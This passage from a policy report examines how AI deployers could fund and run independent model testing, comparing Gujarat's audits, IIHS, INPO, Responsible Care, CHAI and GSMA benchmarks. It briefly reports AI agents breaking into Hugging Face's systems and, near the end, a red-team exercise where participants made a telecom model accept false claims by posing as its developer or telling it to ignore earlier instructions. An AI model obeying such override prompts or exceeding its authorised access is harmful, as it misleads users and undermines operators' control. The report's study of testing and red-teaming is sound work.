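A consortium could copy most of Gujarat's package. It would set the fee for each test, choose the laboratory at random from an approved list, pay it from a common fund that developers might also pay into, and have a second laboratory repeat some of the tests. This would be a large change from NESAS and GCF, where the manufacturer chooses and hires the laboratory.

Suppose a consortium of 40 deployers commissions ten tests a year. Each test costs $200,000, including a modest profit for the laboratory, and a repeat costs the same. Running the lottery and comparing results costs another $100,000 a year. A dishonest laboratory could save $150,000 by inventing a plausible result, but a repeat would always expose the fabrication.

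| Tests repeated | Total yearly cost | Cost per deployer | Penalty needed to make cheating unprofitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.1 million | $52,500 | None would work |
| 2 | $2.5 million | $62,500 | $750,000 |
| 5 | $3.1 million | $77,500 | $300,000 |
| 10 | $4.1 million | $102,500 | $150,000 |

The last column divides the $150,000 saving by the chance of a repeat. Gujarat's rate of 20% would add only $10,000 to each deployer's bill but require a penalty of almost four times the fee. Gujarat could use a modest rate partly because each team audited many plants. If every plant had an independent 20% chance of a repeat check, a team with 15 plants would escape all checks only about 4% of the time, while a laboratory with one AI test would escape 80% of the time at the same rate. A small consortium should therefore repeat more of its tests, perhaps half, or write large penalties into its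 contracts.

Repeat checks are also harder to interpret for AI models than for smoke. Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of attempts at a hacking test, and two honest laboratories each make 100 attempts. Their results will differ by more than 11 percentage points by chance about one time in 20. Both laboratories must also test the same version of the model with the same tools. A bonus for matching the second laboratory could encourage both to use the same weak method. The consortium should therefore reward accuracy only on tests whose scoring it trusts.

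Random assignment is meaningful only if there are enough competent laboratories to draw from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of its experiment, but few organisations can test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Gujarat's regulator could also order a plant to accept its assigned auditor, whereas a consortium could only threaten not to buy from a developer that refused its assigned tester.

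### Payment rules among AI evaluators

As of December 2026, no AI evaluator appears to have published a trial of random assignment or paid repeat checks. The closest example is a pilot by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI tested one of Google's smaller Gemini models for free in August. The test ran in a protected part of Google's computers, where Google could not see the questions and AVERI could not see the model's internal parameters. AVERI graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report, but published no safety score.

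The method would help with repeat checks, since a second laboratory could use the same questions without revealing them to the developer. But the pilot did not test payment rules, because it included no comparison with an evaluator that Google had paid. Some of the software also could not be inspected, and Google's own services helped verify that the protected system was running as agreed.

AVERI refuses cash from leading AI developers and their executives but accepts free use of models from several of them, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges for its services to avoid subsidising private companies. Epoch AI reports in *Our funding* that most of its money comes from grants and donations, but that it also has contracts with large AI companies such as Google. FAR.AI's concern is reasonable,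 because a nonprofit that tests for free spends charitable money on work that very rich companies could afford to buy. If developers paid into a common fund, they could pay for testing without choosing the tester.

Brundage has proposed much the same for audits on a larger scale, with industry pooling its funding or an arrangement in which "auditees can pay but not select". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a framework he wrote with 47 co-authors, argues that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries. Altiorem's summary, *Frontier AI auditing*, lists financial restrictions and disclosure of conflicts of interest among the framework's proposed safeguards. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues instead for compulsory liability insurance, because insurers who misjudged a developer's risks would lose their own money,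 at least for the harm their policies cover.

Payment rules also do not prevent other kinds of influence. In August 2026, researchers from the evaluator METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to MINT Research, the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training. A consortium would need to set the scope of its tests as well as choose the tester.

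Illinois will instead require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028. Developers will hire their own auditors, as they will under the White House accord and as plants in Gujarat did before the reform. There may be too few such developers for a convincing experiment comparing companies. But a consortium could assign laboratories at random for some of its tests, let developers choose the laboratory for the rest, and have a third party repeat both sets of tests.

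## The record of industry-run safety schemes outside telecom

GCF has no measurements to show that its tests improved phones. Some schemes in other industries aim to prevent deaths, accidents or pollution. Governments track these, so researchers can check whether the schemes worked. American insurers test cars they neither make nor sell, nuclear operators inspect one another, and chemical companies wrote a code for themselves.

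### The insurers' crash tests

Three insurance associations, whose members held 80% of the American car insurance market, founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. Since 1995 it has crashed new cars, rated them good, acceptable, marginal or poor, and published the ratings. It usually buys the cars from dealers, so it doesn't need the manufacturer's permission to test them.

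Insurers pay many of the bills when people are hurt in crashes, so they gain from safer cars whoever makes them. They also pay when a customer is liable for hitting a pedestrian, which may be one reason IIHS rates how well cars brake automatically for pedestrians. Economic theory predicts that liability will encourage this kind of protection for people who had no say in the purchase.

IIHS develops new tests to cover types of crashes that its existing tests don't. In 2009 its researchers studied crashes of cars with good ratings in its original frontal test, in which 40% of the car's front hits a barrier. Nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured people in the front seats involved only a small part of the car's front. IIHS's *Using real-world crash data to develop new crash tests* (2019) describes the next steps for two later tests. Engineers try out different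 speeds, barriers and dummies, then write a draft protocol. For those tests, they hoped to go from research tests to published ratings in about three years.

Manufacturers can comment on a draft but have no vote. In June 2026, IIHS posted revised documents for a whiplash test and gave the industry a month to respond, according to its *Future test programs and supplemental information*. Manufacturers therefore know the test in advance, and IIHS wants them to design for it. A car can hardly pass a crash test without being stronger, at least where it hits the barrier.

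IIHS also saves money by accepting some test data from manufacturers. Under IIHS's *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024), established manufacturers may submit their own results for several tests, with video and sensor readings. A newcomer may submit results only for the passenger-side crash test, and only after the car has earned a good rating in IIHS's own driver-side test. A deployers' consortium could also extend trust to developers gradually.

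### What manufacturers changed after 2012

In the small-overlap test, which IIHS introduced in August 2012, only the outer quarter of a car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. IIHS first tested 11 luxury and near-luxury cars. Only the Acura TL and Volvo S60 earned good ratings, and four cars, including the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and Audi A4, were rated poor (Claims Journal, 2012).

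Buyers seem to have noticed. *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test* (Cicchino, 2012) reports that S60 sales at 158 dealers rose 41% from the week before the announcement to the week after. But the week before was unusually slow. Compared with two weeks before the announcement, S60 sales were up only about 16%, though sales of all Volvos fell about 10% over the same period.

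Within about two years, 13 manufacturers had redesigned models for the test, according to *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014). The researchers compared eight models before and after the changes and found that the barrier pushed 6 to 45 centimetres less far into the space around the driver. But in three cases the risk of injury rose, because the stronger structure changed how the car moved and the airbags and belts had not been adapted well enough.

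By 2016 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned good ratings. To find out whether passengers had benefited too, IIHS engineers ran passenger-side crash tests on seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one did well enough for a good rating. In the Toyota RAV4, the worst of the seven, the structure intruded as much as 13 inches farther into the cabin on the passenger side than on the driver's side.

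IIHS encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that meant fixing more cars sooner, then added a passenger-side test in 2017. To catch AI models trained only for its published tests, a consortium would likewise need to keep trying tests it has not yet added to its programme.

### Death rates by rating

When IIHS began its small-overlap front crash rating programme, about 10% of the vehicles tested were rated good and 40% poor. By 2023 nearly every vehicle tested was rated good, according to *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

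*IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) compared driver deaths in frontal crashes to find out whether this saved lives. It adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash. Drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 11% for acceptable cars and 5% for marginal ones, though the 5% could be due to chance. Crash records do not identify small-overlap crashes, so the comparison includes many frontal crashes that the test does not address. The benefit is probably larger in small-overlap crashes.

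A car's size can matter more to its driver's risk of death than its safety rating. IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high among small cars* reports that, among 2017 models, minicars had 82 driver deaths per million registered vehicle years and very large SUVs had 15. The rating alone would not show a buyer most of that difference.

Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, estimate that improvements in five IIHS tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. They calculated lives saved each year as

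F × e × (g − g₀) / (1 − e × g),

where F is the number of deaths, e is the reduction in the death rate that goes with a good rating, g is the share of rated cars on the road that are good, and g₀ is that share at the start. If 1,000 people died in a year, a good rating cut the death rate by 20%, and the share of good cars had risen from 10% to 90%, the formula would give about 195 lives saved.

About half the total comes from the original frontal test, and the driver-side small-overlap test accounts for about 3,600 lives. The small-overlap estimate may be too high, because it assumes that death rates are 20% to 25% lower in good cars than in all other rated cars, whereas Teoh and Monfort found a gap of only 12% between good cars and the worst ones. Teoh and Monfort counted deaths per crash and adjusted for the driver and the car, while the newer estimate uses deaths per registered vehicle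 and makes few adjustments. Some of the 20% to 25% gap may therefore come from safer drivers choosing newer cars.

IIHS is also assessing its own work, and has to separate its influence from that of federal standards and the government's crash ratings. Its influence on car design is still hard to doubt, because manufacturers strengthened the side of the car it tested and often neglected the other. Insurers contributed about $600 million to IIHS and its sister institute over the decades, so the scheme would be cheap even if it had saved a tenth as many lives.

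### Reactor operators who inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Another accident anywhere could have turned the public against every nuclear plant, and within nine months the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes INPO's self-regulation as a surprising success. The title refers to the operators' shared risk.

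Every company that operates an American nuclear power plant has belonged to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) since it was founded. In *Changing Business as Usual*, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. The institute then had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million, which its members paid according to how many reactors they owned.

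INPO inspected each of 66 sites every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other operators for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying plant data, two weeks on site and a week or two writing the report. They watched staff deal with simulated emergencies and looked at how the plant learned from its mistakes. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to do only what was on the list.

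INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% earned a 1, and 10% to 15% earned a 3 or 4. Once a year INPO's president met the operators' chief executives in private and read out all the grades. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

Besides avoiding embarrassment, operators had a financial reason to seek good grades from INPO. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer owned by the operators, covers damage to plants and the cost of interruptions. It charged less for sites with good grades, and an operator that left INPO would probably have lost its cover. But *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the industry's liability insurers did not receive INPO's reports. Federal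 law also limits what operators owe after an accident. The discount therefore reflected the operators' own losses much more than the harm an accident might do to their neighbours.

### The regulator behind INPO

INPO's best-known success depended on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters and scheduled more inspections, but the problems continued, and in 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. An INPO panel then condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO could not close the plant, but its criticism had great influence once the NRC had closed it.

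The two bodies have sometimes relied on each other too much. GAO found that the NRC had cut one kind of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six after 1982, because INPO was doing similar work. Over two years, the NRC also decided about 12 times not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the operators, though INPO's warnings were confidential. INPO replied that if its reports were public, plant staff would be less candid and companies would aim to avoid criticism instead of trying to excel.

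This argument has some force, since inspectors depend on what staff tell them, and James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists confidentiality among the reasons INPO works. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO is lenient. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has at times accused INPO of inspecting some plants without enough rigour, and has asked whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

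The nuclear industry's safety record improved greatly under INPO. The oil spill commission reports far fewer emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s. It is uncertain how much of this improvement INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there were no American plants outside the scheme for comparison, and the NRC was also tightening its oversight after the Three Mile Island accident.

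INPO also did not prevent a near miss at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. An NRC task force concluded that the plant, the industry and the regulator had all failed to properly review experience at other plants, although sharing such experience is one of INPO's main jobs. A good reputation can also make a failure harder to spot. The NRC had considered the owner a good performer and therefore inspected it less, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004).

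INPO is a closer model for the Standards Authority that AI developers are planning than for a deployers' consortium, because its members inspect plants like their own. But the planned authority would have no equivalent of the NRC behind it. Deployers also depend less on one another than nuclear operators do, because a bank can switch to another AI model after a scandal more easily than a utility can replace a reactor that took years to build.

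### Responsible Care: a code without sanctions

In December 1984 a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes for safety and pollution that began in Canada in 1985. The main American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1988. Members assessed their own progress, and for more than a decade the association did not require outside verification. It could expel a company for breaking the codes, but by the late 1990s it had expelled none.

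King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme made members cleaner. They used the federal inventory of toxic releases for 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size and line of business. They found that members improved more slowly against that benchmark than other chemical companies did.

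One explanation is that membership protects a polluter's reputation without requiring much change. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade associations' programmes and found that Responsible Care tended to attract the more polluting companies. A forestry programme that did expel members avoided this problem. Another possibility is that members reported their releases more honestly, since companies supply their own figures for the federal inventory.

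Two later studies by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) cover 1988 to 2001 and try to account for the fact that companies chose whether to join Responsible Care. One found that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. The other, however, found that the programme cut accidents by about 69%, or three a year for every 100 plants.

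One possible explanation for these results is that chemical companies, like the deployers in the pathogen example, care most about harm to themselves. An explosion destroys the owner's equipment and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly affect the neighbours. The safety codes may also have been more practical than the pollution codes.

The association began to require outside certification in the mid-2000s, so these studies do not show how the stricter version performed.

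Offshore drilling had a similar weakness. The American Petroleum Institute (API) wrote the industry's safety standards and was also its main lobbyist. An industry representative told the oil spill commission that API's standards had become a "lowest common denominator" that almost every company could meet. The government copied many of these standards into its regulations, which then had the same weakness. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked on offshore rigs was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, even though many of the same companies operated in both. European regulators required companies to show that they had a full system for managing safety. API had resisted such a requirement for years.

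### Two standards bodies in court

Companies can also use a safety standard against a competitor. In 1971 a small company called Hydrolevel won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller, which dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low. Hydrolevel's device included a time delay. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published the boiler code that most states had written into law. A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code.

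An executive at McDonnell & Miller and the chairman of a subcommittee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) drafted a question to ASME about devices with a time delay, such as Hydrolevel's. ASME passed the question to the same chairman, who prepared the answer. The reply went out on ASME's letterhead and implied that such a device was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device, and Hydrolevel eventually sold its assets for scrap value.

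In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the US Supreme Court held ASME liable under competition law because the volunteers had used the authority ASME gave them, even though ASME had not approved the scheme or gained from it. The court reasoned that liability would encourage standards bodies to police their own committees. A deployers' consortium would face the same legal risk if, for example, a member with a stake in one AI developer helped write a damaging opinion about a rival's model.

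*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a vote on the National Fire Protection Association's widely adopted electrical code. One of the association's expert panels had approved plastic pipe for carrying electric wires. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel pipe for the same purpose, saw this as a threat, so it and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its 1980 annual meeting. The companies paid more than $100,000 for the recruits' memberships and expenses, and group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them how to vote. The meeting rejected plastic pipe by 394 votes to 390.

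The recruits had followed the association's rules, and its board let the result stand. A jury nonetheless awarded the plastic-pipe maker $3.8 million, which the law triples. Allied argued that it had a right to lobby for a code that governments would adopt, but the Supreme Court ruled that this right did not protect a company with an economic interest that used its votes in a private body to restrain competition. The limits on votes in 3GPP and the double majority in GCF make this kind of vote-packing harder. A consortium that let anyone join shortly before a vote would be vulnerable to it.

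### When buyers refuse together

American competition law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include an agreement among buyers to refuse a product. The nearest precedent is *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961). The American Gas Association tested gas appliances and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. Radiant Burners could not get the seal for its heater. It alleged that the tests were not objective, that its competitors influenced them, and that gas companies refused to supply gas for heaters without the seal. The Supreme Court let the case proceed and treated such a refusal as illegal in itself if the allegations were true.

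Courts have since become more flexible. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), which concerned a retailer expelled from a purchasing cooperative, the Supreme Court reserved automatic condemnation mainly for groups with market power or control of something that competitors need. In other cases, a court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. A few dozen deployers with a small market share would therefore be fairly safe, but they would have little influence on a large developer. A group large enough to make its refusal effective would face greater legal risk.

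A safety motive does not by itself make an agreement among competitors legal under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, and in 1986 it rejected dentists' claim that their joint refusal to send X-rays to insurers protected patients. A consortium would do better to argue that its tests give buyers information they could not afford alone, and to show that the tests are objective.

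The safest arrangement is for the consortium to publish its results and each deployer to decide alone what to buy. IIHS tells the public which cars did badly but leaves insurers free to cover them. Under European Commission guidelines from 2023, agreements on standards are normally acceptable if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, access to the standard is fair and nobody has to comply. A binding purchasing rule would fail the last condition and need a separate justification.

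Since 2004, American law has also limited antitrust damages against standards bodies that notify the authorities to the actual loss, rather than three times that amount. This protection does not extend to the companies that take part. A consortium could ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned purchasing rule, though a favourable answer would not stop a developer from suing.

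This weakens the case that deployers are best placed to attach consequences to a failed test. If each member can still buy a model that failed, the test matters only to the extent that buyers face bad publicity or penalties from insurers or customers. A government could remove much of this difficulty by requiring models to pass the test before it contracts for them, or by giving the consortium a legal exemption.

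### The cases side by side

| Scheme | Who pays | What failure costs | State backing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | Insurers | Bad publicity and lost sales | Separate federal standards and ratings | Drivers 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash in cars rated good than in cars rated poor |
| INPO | Nuclear operators | Pressure from peers, higher premiums | A regulator that can close plants | Far fewer emergency shutdowns, but no comparison group |
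| Responsible Care, to 2001 | Chemical companies | Expulsion, in theory | Ordinary environmental law | About 69% fewer accidents but 16% more pollution than comparable plants |
| API standards, to 2010 | Oil companies | Little, unless the government adopted the standard | Regulators copied many standards | Standards that almost all could meet |
| ASME boiler code | Mainly buyers of its codes and services | Exclusion from the market in many places | Most states adopted the code | A competitor's officer misused it in 1971 |
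| Electrical code | Mainly buyers of its codes, and members | Exclusion from the market in many places | Many states and cities adopted the code | Steel companies packed a vote in 1980 |

The two schemes with the best results have different sources of funding, so safer products don't require independent funding. Both have permanent expert staff who examine the product or plant themselves, rather than relying on members to report their own progress, as Responsible Care did. State backing helped INPO, but it also made the boiler and electrical codes worth manipulating.

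These cases do not represent all industry schemes. INPO and IIHS are famous partly because they lasted, and people designing a new scheme naturally look to them. The oil spill commission mentions others that attract less attention. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended it in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". American electric utilities avoided federal rules on coal ash by adopting a voluntary plan, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

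Other schemes decline without closing. After the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spilled 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989, oil companies promised substantial money for research on spill cleanup, partly through a new non-profit, the Marine Spill Response Corporation. The commission found that the companies soon forgot the promise. When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, neither the industry nor the government was ready to contain the oil.

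## AI evaluation run by deployers so far

Since 2021, hospitals, phone operators, banks and other large companies have set up joint schemes for the AI they use. Only a few of these schemes test models, while others write guidance or certify how well a deployer manages the AI it has bought. A hospital can keep excellent records about a tool that gives bad advice, so a certificate for how it manages AI is weak evidence that the tool is safe.

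### Health care's plan for testing laboratories

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) started in 2021 and became a nonprofit in March 2024. Its members include hospitals, insurers, technology companies and patient advocates. In late 2023 its leaders proposed a national network of "assurance labs" to test AI tools before hospitals used them. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* is the fullest account of what happened next, and relies partly on executives who asked not to be named.

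The plan resembled phone certification in how it would check laboratories. Miliard reports in *CHAI* that the coalition drafted its laboratory rules with the ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American accreditor, and used ISO 17025, a standard that phone laboratories must also meet. The results would appear on a "model card", which the coalition compared to the nutrition label on food.

CHAI aimed for more independence than GCF requires. Its chief executive, Brian Anderson, said a laboratory should have no "commercial entanglements" with the company whose model it tests, according to Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024). Anderson also expected members to ask for uniform methods, so that developers could not pick the laboratory that gave them the best result (Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI floats draft framework to certify AI assurance labs*). Lerner and Tirole's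 theory of how sellers shop for certifiers predicts that developers would otherwise do this.

In October 2024, about 80 people from CHAI's member organisations met in Las Vegas and were still asking who the laboratories' customers would be, who would pay, and how poorer hospitals would get to see the results. At the time, Anderson was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year.

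The plan collapsed in early 2025. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that one of the country's best-resourced hospitals was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. Doctors and nurses wanted help monitoring tools already in use more than they wanted tests before purchase. In June 2025 Anderson assured members that the laboratories were "not dead", but now calls them a misstep.

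A small part of the plan survived. In May 2025 CHAI announced a partnership with BeeKeeperAI, a company whose secure platform runs different vendors' heart-failure algorithms on patient data from two medical schools. Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* reports that CHAI had two certified laboratories. Most of CHAI's other partners sell software that helps hospitals track their AI, which is different from independent testing. In February 2026 CHAI told its partners to stop calling themselves certified.

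The failure casts doubt on the idea that deployers will pay to test for harms they would be liable for. Anderson told Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* that when a model is used, the doctor and the hospital are ultimately liable, not the vendor. Free riding may partly explain the failure, since a published model card would help even hospitals that had paid nothing. The tests may also have been worth less than they seemed. An algorithm that predicts heart failure well in New York may do worse on patients in rural Texas, so each hospital would have to monitor its own results anyway. A shared test should be more useful for faults that vary less from place to place, such as a chatbot that reveals one patient's records to another.

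### Did CHAI favour its large members?

Large organisations paid for CHAI and helped run it. Founding health systems, including Duke, Mayo Clinic, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, pledged $1.25 million, according to an agreement obtained by Fierce Healthcare. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were founding partners, which gave each a guaranteed seat on an advisory board. When CHAI named its first leaders, a Google executive and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz were co-chairs of the industry advisory board, and Horvitz also sat on the board of directors. Another Google executive was co-chair of the board meant to represent patients and communities.

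One start-up told Fierce Healthcare that it and some others share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee. The terms are secret, but revenue sharing would give CHAI a financial interest in the success of companies whose products its standards cover.

Investors in start-ups objected to CHAI early. Julie Yoo of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote that big corporations had a strong incentive to seize the market "under the guise of safety". In 2024, Republican members of Congress complained that small businesses had no assured place in CHAI's governance. In October 2025, two senior health officials, Jim O'Neill and Marty Makary, suggested in the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again* that established technology companies and large hospital systems had built CHAI, perhaps to undercut new competitors. They also accused the Biden administration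 of giving it a regulator's job. O'Neill warned that CHAI could become a "cartel", and argued that nobody should feel compelled to submit their work to competitors for analysis.

Anderson replied that CHAI's work was voluntary and unrelated to regulation. About 700 of its 3,000 members were start-ups, and each company had only one seat in a working group, so start-ups outnumbered the large technology companies there. Model cards also did not require companies to reveal trade secrets. KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won't Squeeze Out The Startups* (2025) summarises both positions.

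The officials exaggerated CHAI's power, since it could not keep any product off the market and had tested very little. But two federal health officials had been non-voting members of its board until July 2024, and the Biden administration had promoted the laboratories for months, so a start-up could reasonably have expected the tests to become compulsory in practice. Anderson's figures don't fully resolve the complaint, because a seat in a working group carries less influence than a guaranteed place on an advisory board. The critics had interests of their own, and they have not pointed to a test or decision that CHAI skewed against a small company.

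CHAI had given up the laboratories months before the officials' article appeared, so the article cannot have been the cause. It did lead two founding partners, Microsoft and Amazon, to leave CHAI soon afterwards. Anderson says that no hospitals or other care providers left. A deployers' consortium that took in developers as founding partners would invite the same accusation, even if the developers never voted on a test.

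### Certifying the hospital instead

CHAI turned to helping hospitals manage AI. In June 2025 it partnered with the Joint Commission (2025), an independent body that accredits American hospitals. A year later the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification programme called Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare, which draws on CHAI's guidance. The programme does not validate or certify individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*.

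The first certificate went to Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a group of 18 hospitals in New Jersey, which announced it on 29 July. The assessor used the tracer method, which the Joint Commission also uses in ordinary hospital surveys. Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026) describes how it works. The assessor picks one AI tool from the hospital's inventory and asks for everything connected with it, including the contract, the data the hospital used to evaluate the tool and the hospital's risk assessment. The assessor then asks staff whether they use the tool, how far they rely on it, and whether it helps. At Hackensack Meridian, the assessor chose a long, complicated contract with one of the group's largest corporate partners.

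The certificate covers governance, data management, bias, monitoring and staff training. A tracer can reveal problems that a questionnaire would miss, such as a policy that nobody on the ward has heard of. These problems are probably common. According to Healthcare Dive, more than 80% of American doctors use AI at work, but only 27% of clinicians say they know how their organisation governs it.

Applicants for the Joint Commission's AI certificate pay the certifier a fee based on their type and size, and having the inspected party pay worked badly in Gujarat's pollution audits. Certification took Hackensack Meridian three weeks, though that may only reflect good preparation, because the group had been using its own AI rules for four years. The Joint Commission also designed the certificate to suit everyone from major health systems to small rural clinics (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help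 solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*), which limits how much technical testing it can require.

A hospital that fails the assessment does not receive the voluntary certificate. The vendor of its AI tool loses nothing directly, but if assessors keep asking hospitals how they evaluated a tool, hospitals will probably start asking vendors for better evidence.

CHAI's newer projects also don't test models for danger. In August 2026 it set up a group of nearly 100 members to advise hospitals on cyberattacks that use the most advanced models, with guidance due by the end of the year (*Clinicians Focus On Responsible Health AI*, The NonProfit Times, 2026). Another project helps public health agencies try out generative AI, using licences donated by OpenAI and Anthropic (*Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI*, PYMNTS, 2026). Three years after CHAI's leaders proposed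 the laboratories, Anderson still thinks the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that AI tools work (*CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, Hughes, 2026). The American Heart Association is building a smaller laboratory with the data company Dandelion Health, for heart disease algorithms only.

### What phone operators test

Unlike the Joint Commission, the GSMA, the operators' association, tests models. It launched its Open-Telco LLM Benchmarks in February 2025 (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind behind chatbots). Supporters at the launch included Deutsche Telekom, SK Telecom and Turkcell, but also Huawei, which builds both network equipment and AI models (GSMA, 2025). Operators send in tasks they want AI to do, and a team from across the industry turns these into tests. The GSMA runs the tests and publishes the scores. Developers can contribute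 models and submit results, according to GSMA's *Addressing the AI Accuracy Gap*.

Two of the first four tests measured general mathematics and logic, but later versions concentrate on telecom tasks. The *Open Telco Leaderboard Dataset* includes January 2026 scores on four of these tasks for two small models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

| Test | Task | Questions | Claude Haiku 4.5 | gpt-oss-20b |
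|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleQnA | Answer questions about telecom | 1,000 | 78.2% | 78.3% |
| TeleLogs | Find the cause of a network fault | 100 | 27% | 38% |
| TeleMath | Solve telecom mathematics problems | 100 | 32% | 31% |
| 3GPP-TSG | Classify documents from 3GPP | 100 | 51% | 25% |

With only 100 questions, each score has a standard error of four to five percentage points. The 11-point gap on network faults could therefore be due to chance, but the 26-point gap on 3GPP documents almost certainly is not.

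Other models soon overtook both. In June 2026 TelecomGPT-R1, a model from Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi, topped the leaderboard with an average of 89.6% (Middle East AI News' *Khalifa University built AI model tops global telco leaderboard* (2026)). The university also co-leads the group that shaped TeleYAML, a test of whether a model can turn an operator's instruction into a network configuration, according to Khalifa University's *6G Research Centre*. A model's maker thus helped write one of the benchmark's tests, much as phone manufacturers help write tests in 3GPP. Because anyone can download the model, outsiders can at least repeat the tests.

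A high average score can hide weaknesses. When the GSMA published version 2.0 of the benchmarks, it reported that every model still did poorly on TeleYAML. In September 2026, the GSMA's Naresh Chouhan was still warning that the leading general models do not perform well in telecom settings (Pearce, 2026, *Telcos step up to the AI model challenge*).

At the launch, GSMA promised to evaluate safety as well as capability and energy use. Its plans mentioned checking models for invented facts and for compliance with regulations and ethical standards. But the four tests in the table all measure competence. Competence matters for safety when a wrong setting could cut off emergency calls. However, a competent model may still help an intruder, and its skill at configuring networks could make that help more useful.

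The closest the GSMA has come to a safety test is a red-team exercise, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. At its 2025 trade show in Barcelona, about 40 people competed for prizes by trying to make TelecomGPT, an earlier Khalifa University model, agree with false statements. The 25 statements included claims that 6G was already on sale and that 5G signals could not pass through glass. The operator e& sponsored the event.

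Multiple attacks on the model succeeded, according to the university's Lina Bariah (*Building Trust in Telecom AI*). Some people succeeded by claiming to be the model's developer or telling it to ignore its earlier instructions. Bariah describes such prompts as powerful, yet only 2.5% of the successful attacks are categorised as false authority. The organisers may have classified most of these prompts by subject instead. The account omits the number of attempts, so readers cannot calculate the model's failure rate or compare it with another model's. Bariah deserves credit for publishing weaknesses in the university's own model. Bariah also recommends a structured exercise every three months.

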